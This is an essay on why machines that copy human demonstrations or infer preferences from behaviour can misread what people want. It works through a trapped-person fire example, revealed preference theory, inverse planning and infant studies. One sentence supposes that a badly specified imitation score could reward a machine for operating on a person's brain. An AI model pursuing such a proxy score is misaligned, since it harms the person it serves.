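A robot may also have to depart from the demonstration because its surroundings differ. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a test with four levels, and at each successive level the robot can exactly copy less of what the person did. The robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do it in its own scene without being told how much has changed. They illustrate the levels with a person making tea from a tea bag. The success rates below are averages for four models on real robots, as judged by people. The models had already trained on many other tasks and on ten demonstrations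 of each new one.

| What has changed in the robot's scene | What the robot should do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steep the tea bag with the same motion | 42% |
| The objects are in different places | Steep the tea bag by a different path | 42% |
| The objects are different but of the same kind | Make tea from loose leaves | 39% |
| The objects work in a different way | Mix matcha powder | 29% |

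The drop at the last level comes mostly from the model that did best at the other levels, which fell from 56% to 29%, while another model stayed at 33%. Zhou and colleagues tried only one substitution per task at each level. The difference between the human and robot bodies stayed about the same throughout, so the figures show the effect of a changed scene, not a changed body. They suggest that robots will need to treat a demonstration as evidence about its purpose. In the fire, going to the cupboard that hides the second exit would belong at the last level, since it uses a different object for the same purpose as pushing at the weight.

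Espinosa-Dice and colleagues distinguish errors that more data or better training would remove from the error that remains because no policy available to the robot matches the expert's. The robot must therefore sometimes depart from the demonstration, and it can only learn which departures are serious by practicing and seeing what follows.

To save time, engineers often start a robot's practice runs from situations in the expert's recordings. This can waste practice if the robot could never get into those situations by itself. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get that far. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to add starting points that a good policy within the robot's abilities would reach, and they found the same in experiments on control and walking tasks.

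Another option is to change the demonstration. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) describes a hand-worn device with a display that shows whether the robot could carry out the demonstrator's movement. A person stacking blocks with such a device would see that they were going too fast and slow down. The recordings would then contain successful attempts that took 10 seconds, and a robot that copied the person exactly would stack the blocks 95% of the time.

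### Copying someone more capable

A machine can also perceive or understand less than a person does. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise hand gestures at a junction the way a human driver can.

In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed "robust human imitation" among eight research problems. The researchers wanted a form of imitation that would hold up on difficult intellectual work. They proposed a machine that aims to act as a trusted person would have acted after thinking the matter over, and asked whether anyone could define a measurable score that rises as the machine imitates the person better. In their simplest version, a system trains on a particular person's answers to earlier questions and then has to answer new ones as that person would.

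One solution they considered was a second system, a judge, that tries to tell the machine's answers from the human's. They worried that the judge might be too weak. If it could assess grammar but not content, the first system would learn to write grammatical nonsense. The block-stacking example shows that the judge might also be too good, because the robot could have stacked its blocks if the judge couldn't tell 3 seconds from 10.

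Taylor and colleagues also suspected that imitating an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system that designs engines. They pointed out that a badly written score could reward the machine for operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have done.

Christiano's plan to have machines imitate a person who has AI assistants makes a mismatch more likely, because the assistants may let the person do things the machine in training can't. Suppose a mathematician with a team of AI assistants answers hard questions with a short, brilliant proof 95% of the time and gives up on the other 5%. The machine in training can't produce such proofs, but it can write long, plodding ones, which the team never does, or give up. By the same arithmetic as before, the closest copy it can make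 of the team gives up on every question, with a divergence of 3.0 nats.

The team could make itself easier to copy, as a teacher does for a child, by starting with simple proofs, making them gradually harder, and returning to easier ones when the machine stops learning. Otherwise the engineers need a measure by which a plodding proof is closer to a brilliant one than giving up is. The two proofs may not share a single line and are close only because both answer the question. To write this measure, the engineers must already know that the person wanted an answer.

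## What behaviour leaves open about what a person wants

Engineers who don't know what a person wants could try to infer it from what the person does. Economists have attempted something similar since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to describe consumers by their choices alone. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the idea to a worry about measuring utility, the quantity that consumers supposedly maximise. Most economists thought nobody could measure it, so Samuelson wanted a theory that didn't need it.

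His approach is now called revealed preference, meaning the ranking of options that a person's choices show. An observer who applies it strictly to the trapped person's push learns little about what that person wants.

### A choice ranks only what is on offer

*Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes the standard case. When a consumer chooses one bundle of goods over another they could also afford, economists say the consumer has revealed a preference for the first. The second bundle has to be affordable because someone who buys a bicycle may still prefer a yacht they can't afford.

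The options a person is able to choose between make up the feasible set. In the fire, it contains pushes of different strengths:

$$S = \{\text{push with } f \text{ newtons} : 0 \le f \le 300\}$$

By choosing to push with 300 newtons, the person ranks the hardest push available at least as high as every weaker one. Escape is not one of the options, because no push of 300 newtons or less moves the weight, so the choice doesn't show how they rank escape against anything else.

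Taken literally, the ranking is strange, because every option in $S$ leaves the exit blocked. An observer who went by this choice alone might conclude that the person enjoys pushing. A machine that tried to satisfy that preference would have no reason to move the weight, and some reason to leave it there for the person to push.

Economists normally use many choices to infer a person's preferences. Samuelson's theory uses a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks $x$ when $y$ is available never picks only $y$ when $x$ is available. If a person's choices from many sets are consistent enough, an economist can build a complete ranking from them and use it to predict new choices. The trapped person has probably walked out of hundreds of buildings, and may have bought a smoke alarm. An economist with those records could reasonably predict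 that the person would take an open exit. The prediction would depend on choices made when the person was free to leave, and on the assumption that their preferences haven't changed since.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, objects that if choice defines preference, people have no preferences among things they never get to choose between. His example is the proposal scene in *Pride and Prejudice*, treated as a game in which Darcy decides whether to propose and Elizabeth decides whether to accept. Darcy can't choose to be accepted, but a game theorist predicting whether he will propose has to know how he ranks acceptance, refusal and not asking. The trapped person is in much the same position, because they choose how hard to push, but whether the exit opens depends on what the machine does.

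One way to repair the theory is to define preference by what a person would choose if they had the option. This correctly implies that the trapped person prefers escape, because they would take an open exit. Hausman replies that nobody can observe a hypothetical choice. The evidence for whether King Charles would keep the United States in NATO, if he could decide, is the same as the evidence for whether he prefers that it stay. The repair therefore gives up Samuelson's reason for defining preference by choice, which was that choices can be observed. The machine would also have to predict a choice that the person in the fire has no chance to make.

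### Choices depend on beliefs and manners

Amartya Sen criticised the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that anyone who speaks of "revealing" a preference already assumes there is something behind the behaviour to reveal. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* points out that, if Sen is right, a given action may not express the person's preference, since they might be acting to conceal it.

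They might also be acting out of politeness. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* recounts Sen's best-known example, a guest who would like an apple but leaves the last one for the others. If there are two apples, the same guest takes one. These choices look inconsistent under the weak axiom, but they make sense to anybody who knows the custom. Sen argued more generally in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Likewise, if someone in a burning building gives a colleague the only smoke hood, that doesn't show that they want to breathe smoke.

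Hausman's other main objection concerns belief. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and drinks poison, not knowing that she has taken a sleeping potion and that he could still elope with her. If choice defined preference, he would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet.

A similar problem arises in the fire if the steel bar is lying on the floor, because the person could escape by using it as a lever. If they don't think of this and keep pushing, an observer who relies only on behaviour has to conclude that they prefer staying in the fire to leaving it. The observer can avoid this absurd conclusion by noting that the person didn't know they could get out, but that is a claim about the person's mind.

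A person with a different belief might push the same way for the opposite reason. Suppose they think that the fire is behind the weight and that the weight is about to topple towards them. They brace themselves against it and push with the same 300 newtons in the same direction as before, but now they want it to stay where it is. A helper that inferred they wanted the weight moved would shove it aside and, if the person was right about the fire, let the flames in.

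### The reply that preference is a technical term

Many economists would say that these objections are misplaced because revealed preference was never meant to describe psychology. On this view, a "preference" in an economic model is a short description of a pattern in someone's choices. Hausman quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who write that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Beck rejects the view but concedes that it is coherent. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind, as long as she keeps the everyday sense of the word separate from the technical one.

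The reply also has philosophical defenders. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that economists must take some account of beliefs, but only to describe the options. In Beck's example, a diner called Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. Thoma's economist would describe Sam's option as eating what she took to be avocado, and could still treat preference as a pattern in choice. Critics answer that this brings back the psychology Samuelson wanted to remove. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman still called revealed preference theory completely untenable. The economist Schipper argued against Gul and Pesendorfer that the standard theory has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

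Economists may be entitled to use "preference" as a technical term for a pattern in choices, since a description of choices is often all they need to predict how much bread people will buy. But by that definition, a person trapped in a fire who pushes with 300 newtons has fully satisfied their preference among pushes, even though they burn. Defining the term this way protects the theory, but the theory then no longer describes the person's wishes, which the machine was supposed to serve.

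### The person who lies still

The example gets harder if the person knows that pushing is hopeless, perhaps because they helped carry the weight in and remember that it took five people. The person lies still on the floor, where the smoke is thinner.

A trapped person who despairs and stops pushing still wants to get out as much as before, but the machine no longer has a push to copy. Under the squared-error formula used in behavioural cloning, a machine that also does nothing has an error of zero. A machine that supplies the 1,500 newtons needed to free the person has an error of 2,250,000, nearly three times the 810,000 for a rescue while the person was still pushing.

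Someone who had decided to die in the building would also lie still. Others might be too frightened to move, as happens in real fires. These people want different things or are in different states of mind, but a recording would show the same motionless body in each case.

*A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* argues that even an observer who knows someone's beliefs can't infer their preferences from their choices, because preference and belief aren't enough to produce a choice without a further condition, efficacy. The person on the floor seems to be a good example, since they have the wish and the correct beliefs and lack only the means.

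The machine could ask "Do you want to get out?", and the answer would be better evidence than any amount of film. But a strict revealed preference theorist, who accepts only choices as evidence, can't use the answer as a report of what the person wants. Beck notes that many people find this restriction implausible, because what people say about themselves, like psychological evidence generally, seems relevant to what they prefer.

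Galen Strawson imagined creatures whose wants never show in their behaviour. His Weather Watchers are intelligent and rooted to the ground. They care passionately about the weather and hope for sun or rain, but they can't act and have no tendency to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that Strawson thinks such creatures could still have desires because some things would please them and others would displease them. It adds that some real people with neurological injuries might be in the same position.

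In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam made a related argument against the view that being in pain just means being inclined to behave in certain ways. He imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain as keenly as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. In a more extreme version, they never even mention it.

The person on the floor of the burning building is a much more ordinary case than super-spartans, who suppress their reactions, or Weather Watchers, who have none. If a window blew open, that person would get up at once.

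### Wanting as a disposition to act

That last fact suggests a defence of the link between behaviour and wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire treats a desire as a disposition to act, a tendency that shows itself under the right conditions. In the simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This implies that a person who tends to stutter wants to stutter, so philosophers usually prefer a refined version, in which to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about.

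The person on the floor believes nothing they do will open the exit, so they do nothing. If moving the weight took only 200 newtons and they knew it, they would get up and push. They have this disposition even while lying still, just as a wine glass packed in foam is fragile even if nothing ever breaks it.

It seems right that what a person wants lies in what they would do in other situations, but a machine that copies their actions reproduces only what they do in this one. Even if the machine could predict how they would push a lighter weight, copying that push wouldn't help, because it might apply 200 newtons to a weight that needs 1,500. To help, the machine has to work out what the person's pushes at light weights and dashes through open windows have in common.

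Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, thinks the defence can make the theory uninformative. Anyone who wants something would bring it about if they were able to, other things being equal. If that counts as a disposition, every desire automatically comes with one. This objection matters little in the fire case, where only the weight and the person's beliefs about it need to change. It is more serious for the Weather Watchers, who would need new bodies.

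Some desires don't fit the theory that wanting something is being disposed to act to get it, even if the conditions for acting are set generously. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is wanting a committee to decide in your favour regardless of what you do. Similarly, the trapped person might want the machine to help unprompted, which nothing they do could bring about. Defenders can reply that these are mere wishes, or that the person does have some faint disposition to act. Ashwell (2014) suggests that more recent work on dispositions may undermine the assumptions behind such objections, so the theory may be more defensible than it appears.

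A person can also be disposed to do something without wanting to do it. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way. A trapped person terrified of jamming the weight under a pipe might jam it for the same reason. A machine that inferred people's desires directly from their dispositions would help this person jam it.

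### Competent preferences

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, connects wants to behaviour more loosely. He calls a preference "competent" if modelling the person as having it is very useful for predicting what they do. For example, you competently prefer two bananas to one if you reliably choose two at different times of day and however the offer is phrased. The preference is less competent if your answer depends on which arguments you heard first, even if you sincerely say you have it.

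He suggests a rough score for models of a person. A model gains points for each bit of information it predicts about the person's actions and loses points for each bit needed to write it down. In the fire, "This person wants to get out" scores well because it is short and predicts the push at the blocked exit, the dash for an open window and the answer to a shouted question. A list of the person's movements would have to be very long to predict the same things.

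A person can also want something they have never got. In reply to a reader, Steiner considers someone who has only ever had one banana at a time. A model in which they want two can still be competent if it helps explain how they have reacted to getting one. The same applies to someone who has pushed at a weight for ten minutes without moving it.

Steiner points out that some physically possible sequences of movements would cure cancer, such as typing out the right research paper. He doesn't perform them, yet he has no preference for cancer in the sense he cares about. The model of a person therefore has to include human limitations, and he says that for now we should use common sense about which actions count as available.

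In the fire, the machine therefore needs to know roughly how strong people are. If it assumed that the person shared its own limit of 3,000 newtons, it would take a 300-newton push against the only thing blocking their escape as a tenth of their strength, and might conclude that they were in no hurry to leave. With the correct limit of 300 newtons, it would recognise that they were pushing as hard as they could. The machine is again using the feasible set, but to interpret the push rather than to list what the person has ranked.

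Steiner also admits that competent preferences can conflict. Wanting bacon and wanting to stay slim may both help to predict what somebody eats. He calls a preference one-sided when the evidence for it is overwhelming, and the wish to leave a burning building is about as one-sided as a preference can be. But a preference's competence doesn't measure its importance, because a person may be perfectly consistent when trading trivial things and confused about what matters most to them.

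He doesn't think this method uncovers a person's true values, because he doubts that people have any. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019), he describes trying to build detailed models of people and finding nothing in them that was simply "the values". *Goodhart: Endgame*, which sums up his later thinking, concludes that inferring someone's preferences always requires choosing a way to model that person. He thinks the choice should depend on how people want to be modelled. The trapped person would presumably not want a model in which they were pushing just to get exercise. He also thinks that competent preferences alone don't capture everything that can go wrong.

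### Three goals that fit the same push

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can settle which model to choose, which makes the need to choose one more worrying. They assume the observer knows the person's complete policy, which is far more than any real machine would know, and ask what goal lies behind it.

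They describe a person by a pair. One part is the person's reward function $R$. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the person if it produces the policy $\pi$ that the observer has seen:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows only the policy $\pi$ and has to find both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$.

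In the weak push example, suppose the person isn't sure how heavy the weight is. They think a push of 300 newtons has a 10% chance of clearing the exit, a push of 150 newtons has a 2% chance, and doing nothing has no chance. The table gives the expected score of each action for three different goals.

| Action | Goal: get out | Goal: stay in | Goal: do exactly what they in fact do |
|---|---|---|---|
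| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push with 150 newtons | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Push with 300 newtons | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1 |
| How the person plans | Picks the highest score | Picks the lowest score | Picks the highest score |
| What they do | Push with 300 newtons | Push with 300 newtons | Push with 300 newtons |

The middle column describes someone who wants to burn but always chooses the worst means. Watching them elsewhere wouldn't show that this description is wrong, because someone like this would also walk out of every open door when they wanted to stay in. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, calls such rival explanations "prediction-identical", meaning that no future observation could favour one over the other.

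A person in a burning building who pushes on a heavy weight with 300 newtons might want to clear the exit, hold the weight in place, or just push with that much force. The difference matters because a capable machine would use its own strength to clear the exit if it pursued the first goal, but would hold the weight in place if it pursued the second. The third goal rewards each action that matches the person's, which is very nearly how engineers score an action copier in training. Building a copier therefore amounts to assuming that the person wants to push with 300 newtons and is doing it very well.

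A machine that couldn't tell at all what a person wanted would have no safe option either. Suppose an open exit is worth 1 to a person who wants to leave and −1 to one who wants to stay, and a blocked exit is worth the reverse. A machine that always opens the exit falls 2 points short of the best result if the person wants to stay. One that tosses a coin falls 1 point short on average, whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the machine does, there is some goal for which it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

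When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, written $K$. Take any sensible pair that fits the person. A short program can run the planner to get the policy, then award a point for following that policy. If $R_\pi$ is this new reward and $p_g$ is a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, then

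$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the few extra instructions. The absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible one. Turning "wants to get out and plans well" into "wants to stay in and plans badly" is cheaper still. In Armstrong's blog version of the argument, it takes two minus signs.

They also argue, though they don't prove it, that the sensible pair is usually more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to separate what people want from their particular mistakes, which are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of the person has to include facts like that as errors, which an account that treats every action as exactly what the person wanted doesn't need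 to do.

How simple a pair is depends on the programming language used to describe it, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by requiring a "reasonable" language, but nobody has yet defined "reasonable" precisely.

### Ordinary assumptions about people

Most people would immediately dismiss the middle column of the table. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. For him, this was enough to reject the theory that he wanted to be stabbed and was bad at arranging it. Another reader proposed two general rules. The goal attributed to a person should be simple, and the person should be much better at achieving it than they would be by acting at random.

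These rules work well for the burning building. "Stay in" fails because someone who leaves through every open door is not at all good at staying indoors. "Do exactly what they do" fails because writing it out means listing what the person would do in every situation. "Get out" satisfies both rules.

Armstrong agrees that any particular absurd goal is easy to reject, but a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the true one, and he doubts that a few obvious rules would exclude enough of them. The reader who proposed the two rules noticed a flaw in them himself, that they tend to pick out simple intermediate goals. "Move the weight" is a simple goal, and everything the trapped person does serves it. A machine that mistook it for the person's final goal might keep heaving at the weight even if there were a second exit behind a cupboard, or might clear the doorway by bringing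 down the ceiling.

People still infer each other's wishes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have learned them purely by watching behaviour. But when the psychologists Slovic and Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, the respondents disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The burning building is an easier case, because hardly anyone who saw a person pushing at the blocked exit would doubt that the person wanted to get out.

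Even a sound assumption can mislead when the person makes a mistake. In the smoke, for example, a person might push the weight the wrong way, towards the pipe that would jam it. A machine that assumes people do better than chance and can see what it detects will infer that the person wants the weight jammed. To draw the right conclusion, it also needs an assumption about how well people see through smoke.

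## How an aim can be read from a failed attempt

The trapped person wants the weight to move, but it never does, so an observer has to infer their aim from a failed attempt. Most adults could do this at a glance, and experiments suggest that children can do something similar before they are two.

### Toddlers and the toy that stayed in one piece

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, the psychologist Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects that his laboratory had built, so none of the children could have seen them before. One was a small dumbbell whose two halves fitted so tightly that pulling them apart took considerable force.

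Ten of the children watched an adult pull the dumbbell apart, and another ten watched him try and fail. He gripped both ends and pulled outward, but one hand slipped off and the toy stayed in one piece. He did this three times in about 20 seconds, and neither his words nor his face showed that anything had gone wrong. Then each child had 20 seconds with the toy. His failures with the other objects included dropping a loop he was trying to hang on a prong and missing a button he was trying to press with a stick. The remaining 20 children were controls, who saw neither the successes nor the failures.

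The children who had seen only failures completed the intended acts as often as those who had seen the adult succeed, while the controls rarely did. A child who merely copied the adult's actions would have gripped the dumbbell, pulled, and let one hand slip off the end.

In a second experiment, Meltzoff replaced the adult with a mechanical device. Its two pincers gripped the dumbbell and pulled, and one slipped off as the adult's hand had. Children who watched the device pulled the toy apart less often than children who watched a person. He concluded that 18-month-olds think of people, but not machines, as having goals.

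Other psychologists suspected that the toys revealed the intended act. When the adult failed to drop a string of beads into a cylinder, for instance, the beads still touched the rim, which might suggest where they go. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this idea with copies of the same five objects. In one experiment, some children saw each object before and after the act, while a screen hid what the experimenter did. In another, some children saw the relevant parts touching, but no attempt to do anything with them. Over the full 20 seconds, both groups performed the intended acts as often as children who had watched someone fail.

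So a child can sometimes work out what to do from the objects alone. The pincers are some evidence that the objects don't fully explain what children do, because the pincers moved the dumbbell in the same way as the hand but had less effect on the children. But that comparison covered only one toy, and toddlers may have found the pincers more interesting than the dumbbell. The ability to read an aim from a failed attempt also seems to develop during the second year. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier study reproduced Meltzoff's finding at 18 months but not at 12.

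In the fire, the machine can also use the weight and the blocked doorway as evidence, so it hardly matters there which explanation is right.

### From finishing an action to helping

A child who pulls a toy apart may only be playing, but in 2006 Warneken and Tomasello put 18-month-olds in situations where an adult needed help. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* describes the ten tasks, in which the adult couldn't reach something, met an obstacle, got the wrong result or used the wrong means. In six of them, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often than in a control condition. In one of the six, they opened a cabinet door for an adult who couldn't, which is about as close to the trapped-person case as an experiment with toddlers could ethically come.

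In the other four tasks, the children did no better than in the control condition. A child may have understood what the adult wanted without knowing how to bring it about. *A construct divided*, a review of research on early helping, treats these as separate abilities, since a helper has to recognise both the goal and an intervention that would achieve it. The machine in the fire also has to infer that the person wants to get out and know that an extra 1,200 newtons would shift the weight.

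The same review reports that two-year-olds show signs of physical arousal when they see somebody fail to reach a goal. They calm down once the person gets help, even if it comes from someone other than the child. They seem to care that the person succeeds, regardless of who helps.

Toddlers give this kind of help without being asked or rewarded. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review that compares species, reports that toddlers help in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, and that they help little or not at all when the adult has no problem to solve. This help does not depend on language. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as human infants did, with or without a reward.

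A failed attempt can even make a later success easier to learn from. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, Fagard and colleagues studied seventy 16-month-olds. Infants that age can't yet use a rake to fetch a toy that isn't touching it. Some only watched an adult fetch a toy car with the rake, while others first saw her reach for the car and say "I can't get it". According to *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, an editorial on this and related studies, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool if they had seen what the adult was trying to get.

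### What effort shows

Effort is evidence of how much someone wants a thing. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes an experiment that Shari Liu and colleagues published in 2017. Ten-month-olds saw a character climb a steep hill to reach one goal and refuse to climb for another. The infants expected the character to prefer the goal it had climbed for.

The reasoning behind this is simple enough to write down. Suppose an attempt costs a person $c$ in effort, and they think it has a chance $p$ of working. If they are sensible, they will try only when the goal is worth at least

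$$V \ge \frac{c}{p}$$

A person who puts great effort into an attempt with little hope of success must want the result badly. If pushing takes 1 unit of effort and they give it a 10% chance of working, getting out must be worth at least 10 units to them. At a 1% chance, it must be worth at least 100. Danger can be counted in the same way. *Dangerous Ground*, a study of one-year-olds, gives the example of a parent who shows how much they value a child's safety by running along a cliff after the child.

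The formula depends on what the person believes about their chances, which may be quite different from their actual chances. A machine that gets those beliefs wrong can draw a very strange conclusion about what the person wants.

### Working back from the push

Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, from observed actions to the goals and beliefs that would make them sensible. Cognitive scientists have used it since the late 2000s as a model of how people understand one another. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, state the core of it with Bayes' rule:

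$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed before the person acted. The middle term is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. Multiplying the two terms for each possible goal, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is how likely each goal is given what the person did.

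To fill in the middle term, researchers need a theory of how people choose. Perfect choosers would always take the best action, so one slip would rule out the true goal for good. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule, under which people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't:

$$P(a \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

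Here $U(a)$ is how good action $a$ looks to the person, given their goal and beliefs, and the sum runs over everything they could do. The noise parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the best option. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, so their actions give no evidence about their goals. As $\beta$ rises, they choose the best option more consistently.

Chandra and colleagues use a cartoon that resembles the trapped-person case. A cube of cheese is trying to cross a kitchen, but it is so weak that its moves succeed only 60% of the time. A strong robot can push it along. An inverse planner infers the cheese's goal from the direction it tries to go in, so a failed attempt is as informative as a successful one. The researchers designed animations using this planner as a model of the viewer, and in one study people were nine times as likely to identify the relationship between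 the characters as with ordinary animations.

We can apply the rule to the fire by assuming that escape is worth 10, the effort of pushing is worth −1 and $\beta$ is 1. The machine starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the person wants to get out, is indifferent, or enjoys pushing. If they enjoy pushing, a push is worth 2 to them before subtracting the effort. The person can push or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0.

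If the person thinks a push has a 30% chance of clearing the exit, pushing is worth $0.3 \times 10 - 1 = 2$ to someone who wants to get out. Under the noisy-choice rule, that person pushes with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. The table shows the same calculation for the other hypotheses, and repeats it for a machine that assumes the person knows a push can't work.

| | Wants out | Indifferent | Enjoys pushing |
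|---|---|---|---|
| **Person thinks a push has a 30% chance** | | | |
| Value of pushing | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of pushing | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Posterior after one push | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| **Person knows a push cannot work** | | | |
| Value of pushing | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of pushing | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Posterior after one push | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

In the upper half, the machine's best guess is right, but only by a small margin. In the lower half, it concludes that the person probably enjoys pushing. The arithmetic is correct, because if the person really knew that pushing was useless, wanting to get out would give them no reason to push, and enjoying it would be the better explanation.

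A machine can easily make this mistake. It can predict that the push will fail, and it only has to assume that the person expects this too.

Equal priors are unrealistic, because almost everyone in a burning building wants to get out. Suppose the machine starts with a probability of 0.98 that the person wants to get out, and 0.01 for each alternative. One push raises the 0.98 to 0.99 if the machine has the right account of the person's beliefs and lowers it to 0.96 if it has the wrong one, so the machine would help in either case.

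The inference here rests mostly on background knowledge, and the push adds very little evidence. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't reveal what somebody wants. It also means the machine does best where people already know the answer. In an unfamiliar situation, where nobody could supply a prior of 0.98, the machine would depend far more on its theory of how people act.

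### More pushes, worse conclusions

Even the 0.96 is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a single push. Suppose the machine keeps assuming that the person knows pushing is useless, and counts each new push as further evidence. Each push then makes "enjoys pushing" about 2.7 times as likely relative to "wants out". After five pushes, the machine gives "enjoys pushing" a probability of 0.60 and "wants out" only 0.40, and further pushes widen the gap.

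Raising the value of escape doesn't help. If the machine thinks the person sees no chance of success, it multiplies that value by zero, so a life worth a million counts no more than one worth 10. Assuming that the person chooses more carefully makes the error worse. With $\beta$ at 5, one push misleads the machine as much as five did before.

The remedy is to let the machine be unsure about the person's beliefs as well as their goal. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general formula for inferring both together, following earlier work from 2017. In the fire, suppose the machine keeps its realistic prior about the goal, but thinks it equally likely that the person gives a push a 30% chance or no chance at all. After five pushes, it is 99% sure that they want to get out. It is also 99% sure that they think pushing might work. (A real person's hopes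 would presumably fall with each failure, and a better model would include that.)

Joint inference is harder to compute because the machine has to consider every combination of goal and belief. The 2024 paper simplifies its version by assuming that the observed person knows their surroundings perfectly. That may be reasonable for someone finding their way through a simple puzzle, but the same assumption produced the wrong answer in the fire example.

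A machine can get a person's beliefs right and still misread their aim, because people put things off. Suppose someone hears the fire alarm and has a clear way out, but spends another minute finishing an email. With the same numbers as before, leaving is worth 9 to a person who wants to get out, so the noisy-choice rule gives them about a 1 in 8,000 chance of staying for that minute. A machine that began 98% sure they wanted to leave, and otherwise thought them indifferent, would be less than 1% sure after seeing them stay. The rule allows for small lapses but treats large ones as nearly impossible, even though people have them regularly.

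Engineers can't rely on bad predictions to reveal a wrong model. Suppose the person pushes the weight for 99 seconds, then climbs out when a window blows open. A model that represents them as enjoying pushing predicts 99 of those 100 seconds correctly. Another model correctly represents them as wanting to get out, but predicts that they will give up pushing after 90 seconds. It also predicts that they will climb out of the window, yet it gets only 91 seconds right. An engineer who chose the model with more correct predictions would choose the one that is wrong about what the person wants, and a machine using it would have no reason to move the weight.

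### Acting on the result the person expected

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) is one of several attempts to give machines a better account of human error. It starts from the idea that an action that looks foolish may be sensible given what the person believes about physics. For example, a driver who skids on an icy corner usually wanted to get round it, and steered in a way that would have worked on a dry road.

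Their method has two stages. In the first, the machine watches people attempt tasks whose goals it already knows, and looks for the mistaken physics under which their actions would have been close to the best available. In the second, it no longer needs to know the goal. It takes the person's action, works out what they expected to happen next, and finds the action that will really make it happen:

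$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; D\big(T_{\text{person}}(s' \mid s, a_h) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a)\big)$$

The person's action is $a_h$ and the current situation is $s$. $T_{\text{person}}$ gives the probability of each next situation $s'$ according to the person's beliefs, and $T_{\text{real}}$ gives it according to the true physics. $D$ is the KL divergence, which gave bad results when a robot used it to copy a person's block-stacking. Here it compares what the person expected with what the machine can bring about. If the trapped person thinks 300 newtons will slide the weight aside, the machine looks for a push that will do so and applies it with its own strength.

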